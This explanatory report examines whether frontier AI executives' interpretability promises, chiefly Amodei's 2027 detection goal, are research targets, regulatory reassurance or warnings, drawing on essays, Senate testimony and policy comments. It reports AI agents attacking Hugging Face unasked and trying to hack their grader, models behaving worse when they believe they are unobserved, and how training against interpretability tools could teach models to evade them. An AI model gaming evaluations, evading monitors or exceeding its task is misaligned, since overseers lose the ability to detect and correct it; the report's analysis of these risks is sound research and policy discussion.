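# Interpretability promises by frontier AI leaders in essays, testimony and policy submissions

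## What interpretability is, and two ways to read a promise about it

Interpretability is research that tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from what happens inside it. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic, the AI company he leads, aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Executives of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, also mention this research to legislators and regulators. Such statements may be honest research targets, reassurance that supports lighter regulation, or both.

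### Looking inside a model

A large language model, the system behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, is a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers automatically until the model predicts text well, and no programmer writes the steps it follows to answer a question. Amodei contrasts this with a video game, where a character speaks a line because somebody programmed it in. Anthropic, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), described the strategies a model learns in training as "inscrutable" to its developers. These strategies are spread across the billions of computations the model performs for every word.

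Developers can print out all of the numbers but don't know what they mean. A model contains simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number. Researchers at first hoped to find one neuron per concept, but most neurons responded to many unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so someone who watches only neuron 1 cannot tell a cat from a chair.

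A feature is a pattern of activity of this kind that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Researchers look for features by training a second network to re-express the model's activity using a much larger set of parts, only a few of which are active at any moment. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and guessed that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. The labels people give features are approximate. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) conceded that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

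A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out a step of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They traced a chain in which "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to push the model towards "Austin". To check this, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had identified from a matching sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step helped produce the original answer and that the model had not simply memorised a similar sentence, although the team also found a shortcut operating alongside that step.

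The same researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published were successes. Anthropic added that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's total computation.

This kind of work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a network into parts and steps a person can understand. Interpretability is the wider term, and its emphasis has shifted since Amodei wrote. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a comparable shift at Anthropic, towards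 research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This matters for the 2027 goal because the goal is to detect problems, and a tool might detect a problem without explaining it. A team could in principle reach the goal without a full account of how a model works.

The main alternative to looking inside a model is behavioural testing, in which developers set it tasks and grade what it writes or does. Lindsey calls methods that read a model's outputs and written reasoning "black-box", and methods that inspect its internal activity "white-box". In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI acknowledged that behavioural tests are only proxies, because nobody can place a model in every situation it might meet, and that a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. This can also make a model look worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI found that models with high rates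 of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what an evaluator is after) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained somewhat useful.

Amodei thinks behavioural evidence is weakest for detecting deception. He compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. A model's account of itself can also be wrong without deception. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, but its circuits showed one path estimating the sum and another working out the last digit. Interpretability offers a second source of evidence in such cases. However, the tools show only part of a model, and a scan can miss problems.

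### Hopes, forecasts, targets and commitments

People use "promise" loosely for several kinds of statement that fail in different ways. Amodei's essay contains at least three of these kinds within a few paragraphs.

A hope is a statement of what the speaker would like to happen. Amodei's "long-run aspiration" is a kind of brain scan for AI, a checkup that would be very likely to catch a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He sets no date for it. A speaker can be insincere about a hope or abandon it, but the hope does not become false on a particular date.

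A forecast is a statement of what the speaker expects. Amodei wrote that he "would bet strongly in favor" of interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, that is, between 2030 and 2035. If no such method exists by the end of 2035, the forecast will have failed, regardless of anyone's intentions or effort. Because he offered it as a bet and claimed no certainty, its failure would count against his judgement but would not show bad faith.

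The 2027 goal is a research target, meaning a result that a group says it is trying to reach but does not guarantee or necessarily expect. A group may work hard and still miss its target, which is common in research and no disgrace. But if it never pursued the target seriously, its statement was misleading from the start. The essay does not explain why Amodei's bet covers later years than his goal. He may have meant the goal as a stretch, or detecting "most model problems" may be a lower bar than the full diagnostic scan.

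A commitment binds the speaker to do something and invites others to rely on it. Sensible commitments concern acts within the speaker's control. On its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals, Anthropic committed to finish an internal report on data retention and then, within six weeks, either publish a new goal or announce that it would not. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it finished the report on 29 March 2026 and decided by 5 May against a new goal, so it kept the commitment. If it had stayed silent, it would have broken the commitment, even with a good excuse.

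People disagree about where a plan ends and a commitment begins. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), objects that version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks, was "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company could change the contents at any time. Critics can make the opposite error by calling every missed research target a broken promise. Companies can benefit when listeners treat a target as a scheduled delivery.

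### Target, reassurance or warning

On a charitable reading, the 2027 goal is the kind of ambitious date research groups set to focus their work and attract colleagues. Amodei says Anthropic made mechanistic interpretability central to its direction when it was founded. Its researchers publish the limits of their methods alongside the successes. On this reading, a listener should treat the goal like a medical laboratory's aim of having a working test in two years, and ask how the work is going.

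On the suspicious reading, a promise about interpretability helps a company put off regulation. Few legislators can judge a paper on features, but they do hear a chief executive describe an "MRI for AI" and give a date for it. A legislator who believes that a technical remedy is two years away has less reason to impose a legal one now. In the same essay, Amodei argued that it made no sense, at that stage, to mandate such scans, and asked for "light-touch rules" on disclosure instead. The company loses little if it misses the date and few people notice.

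Both readings can be true because they concern different things. Whether the goal is a real target depends on the speaker's intentions and on what the company does to reach it. The promise reassures if it lowers the audience's concern or their demand for outside rules, even if the speaker doesn't want that. The speaker's sincerity doesn't determine whether a committee is reassured, so evidence of sincerity, such as a large research team, doesn't show that nobody was. For the same reason, an official may repeat the claim as a reason to hold back even if the speaker was sincere.

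The statement can also be read as a warning or an appeal for help. Amodei told readers outside the field that they were right to be alarmed, and called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, invited academics and neuroscientists to join the field, and advertised jobs at Anthropic. Still, someone who names a danger and a promising cure together may alarm some listeners and reassure others.

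The readings do predict different conduct, at least in part:

| Evidence | Working research target | Reassurance | Warning or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | The company says what result would count | The wording stays vague | The stress falls on the gap, with or without a criterion |
| Resources | Staff and computing power follow the goal | Spending bears little relation to the goal | The speaker asks others for researchers and funds |
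| Follow-up | Dated progress reports and admitted misses | Nobody grades the goal | Repeated alarms while the gap remains |
| Audience | Researchers hear the same claim, with the same caveats, as officials | The claim appears mostly before officials | The speaker addresses anyone able to help |
| Policy requests | Requests change as the methods and risks change | Requests for lighter rules accompany the claim | Requests for action or for more time |

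Anthropic has shown that it can write a target that outsiders can grade. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. The company declared "moderate confidence" and in October reported success, saying its system had beaten the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons on biological weapons safeguards and tied in the other. The company graded these comparisons itself. The 2027 goal in Amodei's essay has a date but no test of success.

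Some evidence fits the research-target and reassurance readings equally well. Both predict optimistic language, a visible research team, striking demonstrations and opposition to mandates. If the methods are immature, an honest scientist will say that a law requiring them is premature, and a company that wants few rules will say the same. Vagueness is also somewhat ambiguous, because it is hard to set a numerical target without an agreed measure of interpretability. A missed date proves little by itself, since serious attempts and empty talk can both end in one. Better evidence is whether testimony includes the caveats from a technical paper, and whether a company reports its own shortfalls without prompting, because candour in these cases can hurt the company.

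Policy requests also need careful reading because Amodei's have changed since his light-touch request of 2025. By June 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026), he considered transparency rules insufficient and wanted mandatory third-party testing, with a government agency able to block dangerous models. Common Dreams, in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), covered a still stricter proposal that he published on 30 November. Reassurances about risk also do not always accompany requests for lighter rules. In the November essay, which thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wrote of AI's risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

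### Essays, testimony and regulatory comments

How much a statement can show depends partly on where it appears. An essayist chooses the subject, length and audience, and faces no cross-examination. Amodei could address researchers, rival companies, governments and job applicants in one essay, so it is hard to assign a single purpose to any sentence in it.

Testimony goes to legislators who are considering whether to act. A witness before a US congressional committee usually submits a written statement, speaks for a few minutes and then takes questions, so the members decide much of what is discussed. Witnesses easily drop caveats in short answers, so a missing caveat in an oral reply is weaker evidence that the witness meant to reassure than the same omission in a prepared text.

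A regulatory comment is a response to a request for comment, in which a government publicly invites views before it makes policy. Specialists read these comments, which are openly meant to influence what the agency does. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, sent to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration in response to a 2023 request, answers the agency's numbered questions and attaches recommendations. In it, Anthropic asks for more interpretability funding and argues that mandating interpretable models would be premature.

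The legal risks also differ. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency or in a congressional committee's investigation, and a witness under oath also risks prosecution for perjury. Publishing an essay does not in itself create these risks, though consumer-protection law can reach deceptive claims and securities law can reach claims that mislead investors. Securities law became more pressing for Anthropic in 2026. As thezvi noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company had by late October filed an S-1, the registration statement for a US share offering. All these rules apply mostly to statements of present fact, such as what a company's tools can already detect, and to goals that the speaker did not really hold. They do not ordinarily punish a speaker for missing a goal that was sincere.

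## What executives have promised in public essays

*The Urgency of Interpretability* gives the 2027 goal in half a sentence, within a paragraph that urges researchers in companies, universities and nonprofits to work on interpretability. Amodei tells them that this is an ideal time to join the field, that Anthropic is "doubling down on interpretability", and that it also invests in interpretability startups. His requests to governments start three paragraphs later. The placement suggests that he had researchers in mind first, although an official reading the essay would reach the goal about a minute before the request for light-touch rules.

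### Three dates in one essay

Amodei writes that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for very powerful AI, could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aims to meet its detection goal by 2027. Amodei bets that a reliable "MRI for AI" will arrive within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035.

If powerful AI arrived in 2026 or 2027, the full scan would follow three to nine years later. Amodei could therefore win his bet and still have no scan ready for the first systems that needed one. He acknowledged this, writing that "we might not have even this much time" and that interpretability was in a race with model intelligence. The 2027 goal, which he states in half a sentence, is his only interpretability date that falls close to the danger. His argument relies heavily on it, because without it the threat would come in the 2020s and the remedy in the 2030s.

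The gap is less stark for two reasons. "As soon as" gives an early date for powerful AI, not the one he thought most likely. He also said the race was not all-or-nothing, because every advance in interpretability makes developers somewhat better at diagnosing problems. A tool that finds some problems in 2027 would be useful even if the full scan were years away.

Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI is now roughly a year later than the one he gave in 2025. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on AI's risks, he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, he wrote that it was likely if existing trends held for another year or two, which points to 2027 or 2028. The later date gives interpretability a little more time.

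In his 2025 essay, Amodei felt that the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", though he called the remaining task Herculean. He was very concerned about deploying a "country of geniuses" without a better grasp of what happens inside it. He called total ignorance of such systems "basically unacceptable" because they would be central to the economy and national security and would act with great autonomy.

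That last phrase is stern but easy to satisfy. Anthropic had already found millions of features by then, so it could argue that nobody was *totally* ignorant any more. Amodei also didn't promise to hold a model back if interpretability fell behind. The closest he came was a forecast that scans would likely be a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, such as those at "AI Safety Level 4", one of the stricter tiers in its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time.

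### The wording of the goal

Amodei's stated goal is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He doesn't say which models would be tested, what error rate would be acceptable or who would judge the result, so each part of the phrase can be interpreted loosely or strictly.

"Reliably" could mean that the tool gives the same answer when two teams use it on the same model. It could also mean that the tool keeps working on new models, including ones that behave differently when they recognise a test, or that it rarely raises false alarms. A tool could give consistent answers without meeting either of the other two standards.

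To "detect" a problem is to notice that it exists, which is much less than fixing it or showing that no other problem remains. The difficulty of detection varies widely. An investigator who already suspects that a model flatters its users can look for features related to flattery, while one with no lead has to search millions of features for something nobody has described. The phrase also leaves open whether interpretability must find the problem by itself. Amodei reports an experiment in which a "red team" secretly gave a model a flaw and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. If that counts as interpretability detecting a problem, the goal is much easier to reach than if the tools must work alone.

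"Most" means more than half, but the fraction depends on whether a developer counts kinds of problem or individual cases, and whether it weights them by severity. If a model has nine harmless quirks and one tendency to sabotage its developers, a tool that finds only the quirks has found 90% of the problems but missed the only harmful one. Nobody has a complete list of the problems in a real model, so nobody can calculate the fraction found. Researchers instead plant flaws and count how many they recover, but planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

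"Model problems" seems to cover a wide range, judging by the rest of the essay. Amodei's list for the eventual brain scan includes deception, power-seeking, weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), and the strengths and weaknesses of the model as a whole. Elsewhere he mentions dangerous knowledge and the occasional mistakes that keep AI out of high-stakes financial work. A tool for finding deception might be useless for finding errors in arithmetic. He doesn't say whether the 2027 goal covers the whole list or only the problems that bear on safety.

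Anthropic's deadline of "by 2027" can be read in two ways. Read strictly, it means before 2027 begins, about 20 months after the essay's publication. Read generously, it means by 31 December 2027, about 32 months after publication. If the work is unfinished on 1 January 2027, whether Anthropic has missed its goal will depend on which reading is used.

The wording is vague enough that Anthropic could claim success with quite modest results, and its critics could claim failure even if the results were quite good. This doesn't show that the vagueness was deliberate, since essays for general readers don't usually include test protocols.

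### A worked example

The readings can be far apart. In a hypothetical test, researchers run a detection tool on 40 models, of which 20 have a planted flaw and 20 are sound. The tool flags 14 of the flawed models (70%, which is "most" of them) and 4 of the sound ones (a 20% false alarm rate). Of its 18 alarms, 14 (78%) are correct.

Half of the models in this test were flawed. Suppose that in real use only 5% are, and that the tool performs exactly as it did before. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are flawed and 950 are sound:

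| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 70% of 50 = 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Sound | 20% of 950 = 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 225 | 775 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 225 alarms (about 16%) are correct. The tool hasn't become any worse, but sound models are now so common that a modest rate of false alarms among them produces far more alarms than the flawed models do.

Even so, an alarm raises the chance that a model is flawed from 5% to about 16%, and a clear result lowers it to about 2% (15 ÷ 775). If an alarm only starts a closer investigation, a company might accept five false ones for every real one. False alarms would matter much more if each one meant cancelling a release, and missed flaws would matter much more if nobody looked further after a clear result. Reducing false alarms would also make the tool's alarms much more reliable. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of sound models,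 it would raise about 10 false alarms alongside the 35 correct ones, so about 79% of its alarms would be correct.

A test on 20 flawed models is also small. With 14 successes out of 20, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 46% to 88%, so this result wouldn't firmly establish that the tool finds more than half of flawed models. A frontier company releases a handful of models a year and will never screen a thousand, but the same arithmetic applies if it searches a single model for a thousand possible flaws.

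### Keeping the scan out of training

How a company uses its tool also affects how reliable a clean result is. In the eighth footnote to the 2025 essay, Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the data that developers hold back from training to check whether a system has learned something general. If test examples leak into training, a high score may show only that the system has learned those particular examples.

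Amodei compares the methods that shape a model's behavior to a training set. These methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer the model. In this comparison, interpretability is an independent check that can catch a model that training has only taught to look well behaved.

He draws two conclusions. The first is that developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on what interpretability tools show. Suppose a tool tracks features linked to deception, and the developer penalises the model whenever they become active. Training changes the model in whatever way reduces the penalty. The model may stop deceiving people, or it may keep deceiving them through activity the tool doesn't track. The features become inactive in both cases, so the developer can no longer tell which has happened.

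The second is that developers shouldn't use the tool too many times while changing how a model is trained, because each use reveals a little about how to pass it. The invented tool above missed 30% of flawed models. A company might scan a flawed model, change the training, scan again, and stop at the first clean result. If none of its changes removes the flaw and the scans are independent, the chance of a clean result is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, within three scans and about 97% within ten. In practice a tool would tend to catch or miss the same flaw each time, so the real figures would be lower, but the company would still be partly selecting for flaws that its tool can't detect. Amodei thinks that this kind of leak is much slower than the first.

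The footnote considerably limits Amodei's comparison with a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. A disease doesn't learn to evade an MRI when the doctor repeats the scan, but a model might learn to evade an interpretability tool if a developer keeps scanning and retraining it. Developers have an obvious reason to use the tool to remove the flaws it finds, but each such use makes it less reliable as a check. Amodei recommends treating the tool with the same care as a hidden exam when assessing important models, though he doesn't bind Anthropic to doing so. This suggests that, in grading the 2027 goal, a detection rate should count for little if the developer has already tuned the tested models to satisfy the tool.

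### The goal in the later essays

Amodei's later essays keep the argument for interpretability but soften the promise. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026), proposes four defences against AI systems that act on their own against human interests: (1) training models to have good values, (2) using interpretability to look inside them, (3) monitoring them in use and publishing what goes wrong, and (4) getting companies and legislators to act together.

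He reports progress made since the 2025 essay. Anthropic had begun to use mechanistic interpretability in "audits" of new models before release, searching for deception, scheming, power-seeking and a tendency to behave differently when evaluated. Its interpretability team had also altered a test model's beliefs so that it thought it was not being evaluated, and the model then behaved worse. This suggests that ordinary behavioural tests can make a model look better than it is, which supports the case for examining its internals. Unlike hopes, these claims concern work Anthropic has already done, so outsiders can in principle check them.

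Amodei is more careful about what interpretability will be able to do. He says it allows developers "in principle" to work out how a model would act in a situation they can't test, and again "in principle" to tell whether the model is saying something it believes to be false. He compares this with opening a watch that ticks normally and finding a part that will fail next month. The passage on interpretability contains no date, and training is the only one of the four defences with a dated goal. Amodei called it feasible, during 2026, to train Claude so that it "almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution", the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants it to have. The terms "almost never" and "the spirit" would be as hard to grade as "reliably" and "most".

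*Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, doesn't mention interpretability. In it, Amodei calls for mandatory third-party testing in four areas, including loss of control of AI systems. He gives no method for testing loss of control, although in 2025 he thought behavioural evidence was especially unreliable for that danger. The omission is weak evidence that he has lost confidence in interpretability, because a policy essay can reasonably leave methods to the testers, and he warns that fixed lists of requirements tend to miss the largest risks. The essay shows that he could argue for binding rules without first waiting for interpretability to mature.

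By September he wanted more time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He proposed three steps:

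1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and training. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
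3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thought that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment, the work of making models act as intended. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said the extra time would also improve interpretability, testing and companies' operations. The 2027 goal was then less than four months away if it meant the start of the year, and nearly sixteen if it meant the end. Asking for more time to work on interpretability seems at odds with a goal so close, but it isn't an admission of failure, because a company might learn to find most problems in its present models and still need years to do the same for much stronger ones.

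In the September essay, Amodei also reverses a judgement he made in a 2025 footnote. He thought then that slowing AI down to address its risks, even among companies in democratic countries, was like trying to stop "a freight train with your toe". He considered it barely possible if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, and he expected interpretability to be the most likely source of that evidence. When he changed his mind seventeen months later, he cited the pace of progress and the observed actions of a group of agents rather than interpretability findings.

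The first of the three steps bears on a weakness of the 2027 goal: Anthropic would be judging itself. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) points to Amodei's concession about the long reports the company publishes on its models: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators with inside access could examine a claim that interpretability now detects most problems, including the cases it missed, but only if the company had said what the claim meant.

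In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, on "how well we can look inside it to see what it is actually doing", and on whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Interpretability is one of several conditions for safety in this account, and it would protect no one if a company saw a warning and released the model anyway. Amodei did not name interpretability in any of his five principles for legislation, which were risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

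Amodei's optimism in the sequel drew objections. thezvi complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job, and thought Amodei has to take this position because Anthropic's strategy makes no sense otherwise. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubted that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If Lifland is right, meeting the 2027 goal would leave much more of the alignment problem unsolved than a hopeful reader of the 2025 essay might suppose.

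### What the leaders of OpenAI and Google have said

Leaders of the other large companies have admitted the same ignorance, sometimes more bluntly than Amodei. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the United Nations' AI for Good summit in Geneva in May 2024 that "we certainly have not solved interpretability". When his interviewer asked whether that was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models, Altman replied that people generally considered the existing systems safe and robust. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, which owns Google DeepMind, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023 that people in the field don't fully understand part of how these systems work and call it a "black box".

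On those occasions, neither man said when the problem would be solved. OpenAI did set itself a deadline in 2023 with its Superalignment programme, but that programme concerned the control of superintelligent AI as a whole. Altman's reply in Geneva reassured his audience without promising anything about interpretability. He relied on the record of existing models, whereas Amodei in 2025 relied on a tool that didn't yet exist. Listeners can check that record today, but it provides little evidence about stronger models. Amodei's tool might cover those models, though nobody can check this yet. Both remarks are old by the standards of the field, so they show what the two executives conceded at the time, not what the tools of late 2026 can do.

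In September 2026 several leaders responded to Amodei's call to slow down. According to The Indian Express, Altman said he agreed and that the question had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported his promise that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call too, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support. These replies were about pacing, and they don't show that OpenAI, xAI or Google DeepMind shares Anthropic's 2027 goal, or that their leaders expect anyone to reach it.

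### How a goal becomes a prediction

Amodei's wording makes the 2027 goal easy to misreport. He states it in quotation marks as a complete present-tense sentence, and only the surrounding words identify it as a goal. A writer who accurately quotes just that sentence and adds the date turns the goal into a forecast.

On 24 April 2025 the technology news site TechCrunch reported the essay under the headline "Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models by 2027". The headline presented this as an aim, but made the aim sound larger than it was. Opening the black box suggests understanding how a model works, while Amodei's goal for 2027 was only to detect most problems. He gave 2030 as the earliest date for the fuller diagnostic scan.

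The title of Ball's article on the September essay, which includes the words "Two More Years to Understand His Models", makes a similar change. Amodei wrote only that developers could greatly reduce the risk with "an extra year or two", depending on how they used it. The title changes this to a fixed period after which he will understand the models. A hurried reader might well conclude that Amodei expects to do so by late 2028, which he didn't say in that passage.

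Press reports can also weaken a warning. The Indian Express called the attack on Hugging Face an "experiment", but OpenAI's agents were attacking a real company that had nothing to do with their task. Nobody had intended the attack, and for Amodei that was a large part of the reason to slow down.

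## What executives have told legislators

Amodei wrote testimony for a hearing on 25 July 2023 before the US Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) mentions interpretability twice in six pages. This was almost two years before he published the 2027 goal, and he promised less than in his 2025 essay and asked for stricter rules.

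The first mention of interpretability comes in a list of Anthropic's research, after constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Amodei credited the company with "foundational works in AI interpretability" and added a few lines later that its safety measures were far from perfect.

His second mention of interpretability comes in his account of AI's risks, which he sorted by how soon they would arrive. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems. Within two to three years, AI might help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks, and he spent most of the testimony on that danger. In the longer term, autonomous systems might threaten humanity as a whole. He wrote that interpretability was "designed to someday help with long-term risks". He then called these risks too abstract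 and distant to address easily through policy, and suggested that Congress practise on the nearer ones.

### What Amodei asked for in 2023

Amodei recommended securing the supply chain for AI chips and models, setting up a "testing and auditing regime", and funding research on measuring AI systems. The second recommendation, which was the most demanding, would require new models to pass a battery of safety tests during development and again before release, and would keep models that fell short of the standards off the market. Anthropic and six other companies had just made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and he wrote that legislation "could go further by mandating these tests for all models".

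He also told the senators that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", because developers found AI systems hard to control even when they made safety a priority. He thought this "may be a necessary outcome", but hoped that companies would instead race to be the first to meet the standards.

Amodei's third recommendation addressed a weakness in the second. He wrote that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and that developers could not easily learn what bad behaviour a model was capable of without releasing it widely. He therefore wanted Congress to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, and to have NIST oversee the tests. Anthropic had argued the month before, in its comment to a federal agency, that mandating interpretable models would be premature. The two positions are compatible, because a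 law can require a model to pass a test without requiring anyone to explain its internal workings.

### How the senators responded

The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), covers a little over two hours of discussion. Amodei's opening remarks repeated the list of research but left out the sentence about long-term risks. He returned to interpretability once, when Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about a bill to make social media companies share data with researchers. He agreed that this kind of transparency mattered and added that some of Anthropic's research looked inside AI systems to see why they made their decisions.

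Klobuchar said "Okay", and when he tried to continue she told him that she had to give her colleagues their turn. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, promised to "circle back to the black box algorithms", which he called a major topic of interest, but nobody mentioned them by that name again during the hearing. Lack of time is the most likely explanation, since senators had seven minutes each per round. The exchange doesn't show whether Klobuchar found the research reassuring or took much notice of it.

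Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who testified alongside Amodei, was blunter. He said the internal principles of large language models "remain a mystery" and that "we don't even know what their objectives are". He proposed that the law should force companies to withdraw any system that broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons, until they could show that it would never break them again. A company that couldn't show this might go out of business. Russell thought the threat would give companies a strong incentive to understand their systems, or to redesign them until they did. On this view, legislators would not need to wait for interpretability research to mature before passing strict rules, because the rules would speed it up.

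Blumenthal liked the idea of recalls but did not address the point about understanding. He remembered from his time as a state attorney general that many consumers ignored recall notices, so he wanted an enforcer with real powers. Amodei also supported recalls. He expected that developers would, at least once and perhaps repeatedly, wrongly conclude from testing that a system was safe. That he volunteered this suggests he was not mainly trying to reassure the committee.

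Amodei wanted money for measurement and powers of enforcement at the same time. He said that if nobody could measure the risks, all the regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp". A legislator could use that remark to argue that rules should wait for better measurement, but Amodei urged Congress to have restraints in place by about 2025 or 2026 and warned of "a really bad time" otherwise. His most reassuring remark to the senators was that "it's all going to work out well" once people could measure the benefits and dangers of these machines, which depended on the testing regime he was asking Congress to create.

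The transcript contains no sign that interpretability made any senator less willing to regulate. Blumenthal said at the start that the witnesses' written testimony reinforced the public's nightmares about AI. He already favoured a new agency, licences for high-risk development and independent testing, and he ended by saying the country could not depend on private industry. He also cited the companies' voluntary commitments as proof that safety rules were achievable and would not stifle innovation. Evidence that a company can do safety work may strengthen the case for making that work compulsory.

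### Kaplan's hope of a code review

Anthropic gave the Senate a fuller account of interpretability that December, when Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, took part in one of the AI Insight Forums, a series of discussions organised by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) compared mechanistic interpretability to taking apart an unknown and possibly unsafe computer program to see how it works. He hoped it "may eventually" allow something like a "code review", in which programmers inspect one another's work. Anthropic would examine a model and either identify unsafe aspects or "provide strong guarantees of safety".

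The second result would be far harder to achieve, because Anthropic would need to know that its inspection had missed no serious danger. The 2027 goal is much less demanding. As evidence of progress, Kaplan wrote that researchers understood much more than a year earlier, including the mechanisms behind memorisation and copying. These mechanisms are small parts of what a model does, and understanding them is far from enough to guarantee that an inspection would catch every serious danger.

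Kaplan called the problem very difficult but said Anthropic was optimistic that it was tractable. He gave no date, so he was expressing a hope rather than setting a research target.

Interpretability was only one of six lines of research he described, so his statement did not suggest that Anthropic was relying on it alone. He thought the most promising path to safe and transparent systems, up to and somewhat beyond human ability, might be "process-oriented" learning, in which developers train a model to master the steps of a task instead of rewarding only the final result.

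Kaplan asked for less regulation than Amodei had in July, and proposed no particular law. He described the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic had adopted that September. He said it implicitly required the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. He called such policies "a valuable prototype and test case for potential downstream regulation", and wanted companies to try them out and share the lessons with policymakers.

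A prototype can lead to binding rules or become a reason to postpone them, and Kaplan did not say how long legislators should watch the experiment. The most reassuring sentence in his written statement was that existing systems posed no imminent concern. That assessment was based on what models could do in 2023 rather than on what interpretability might later achieve.

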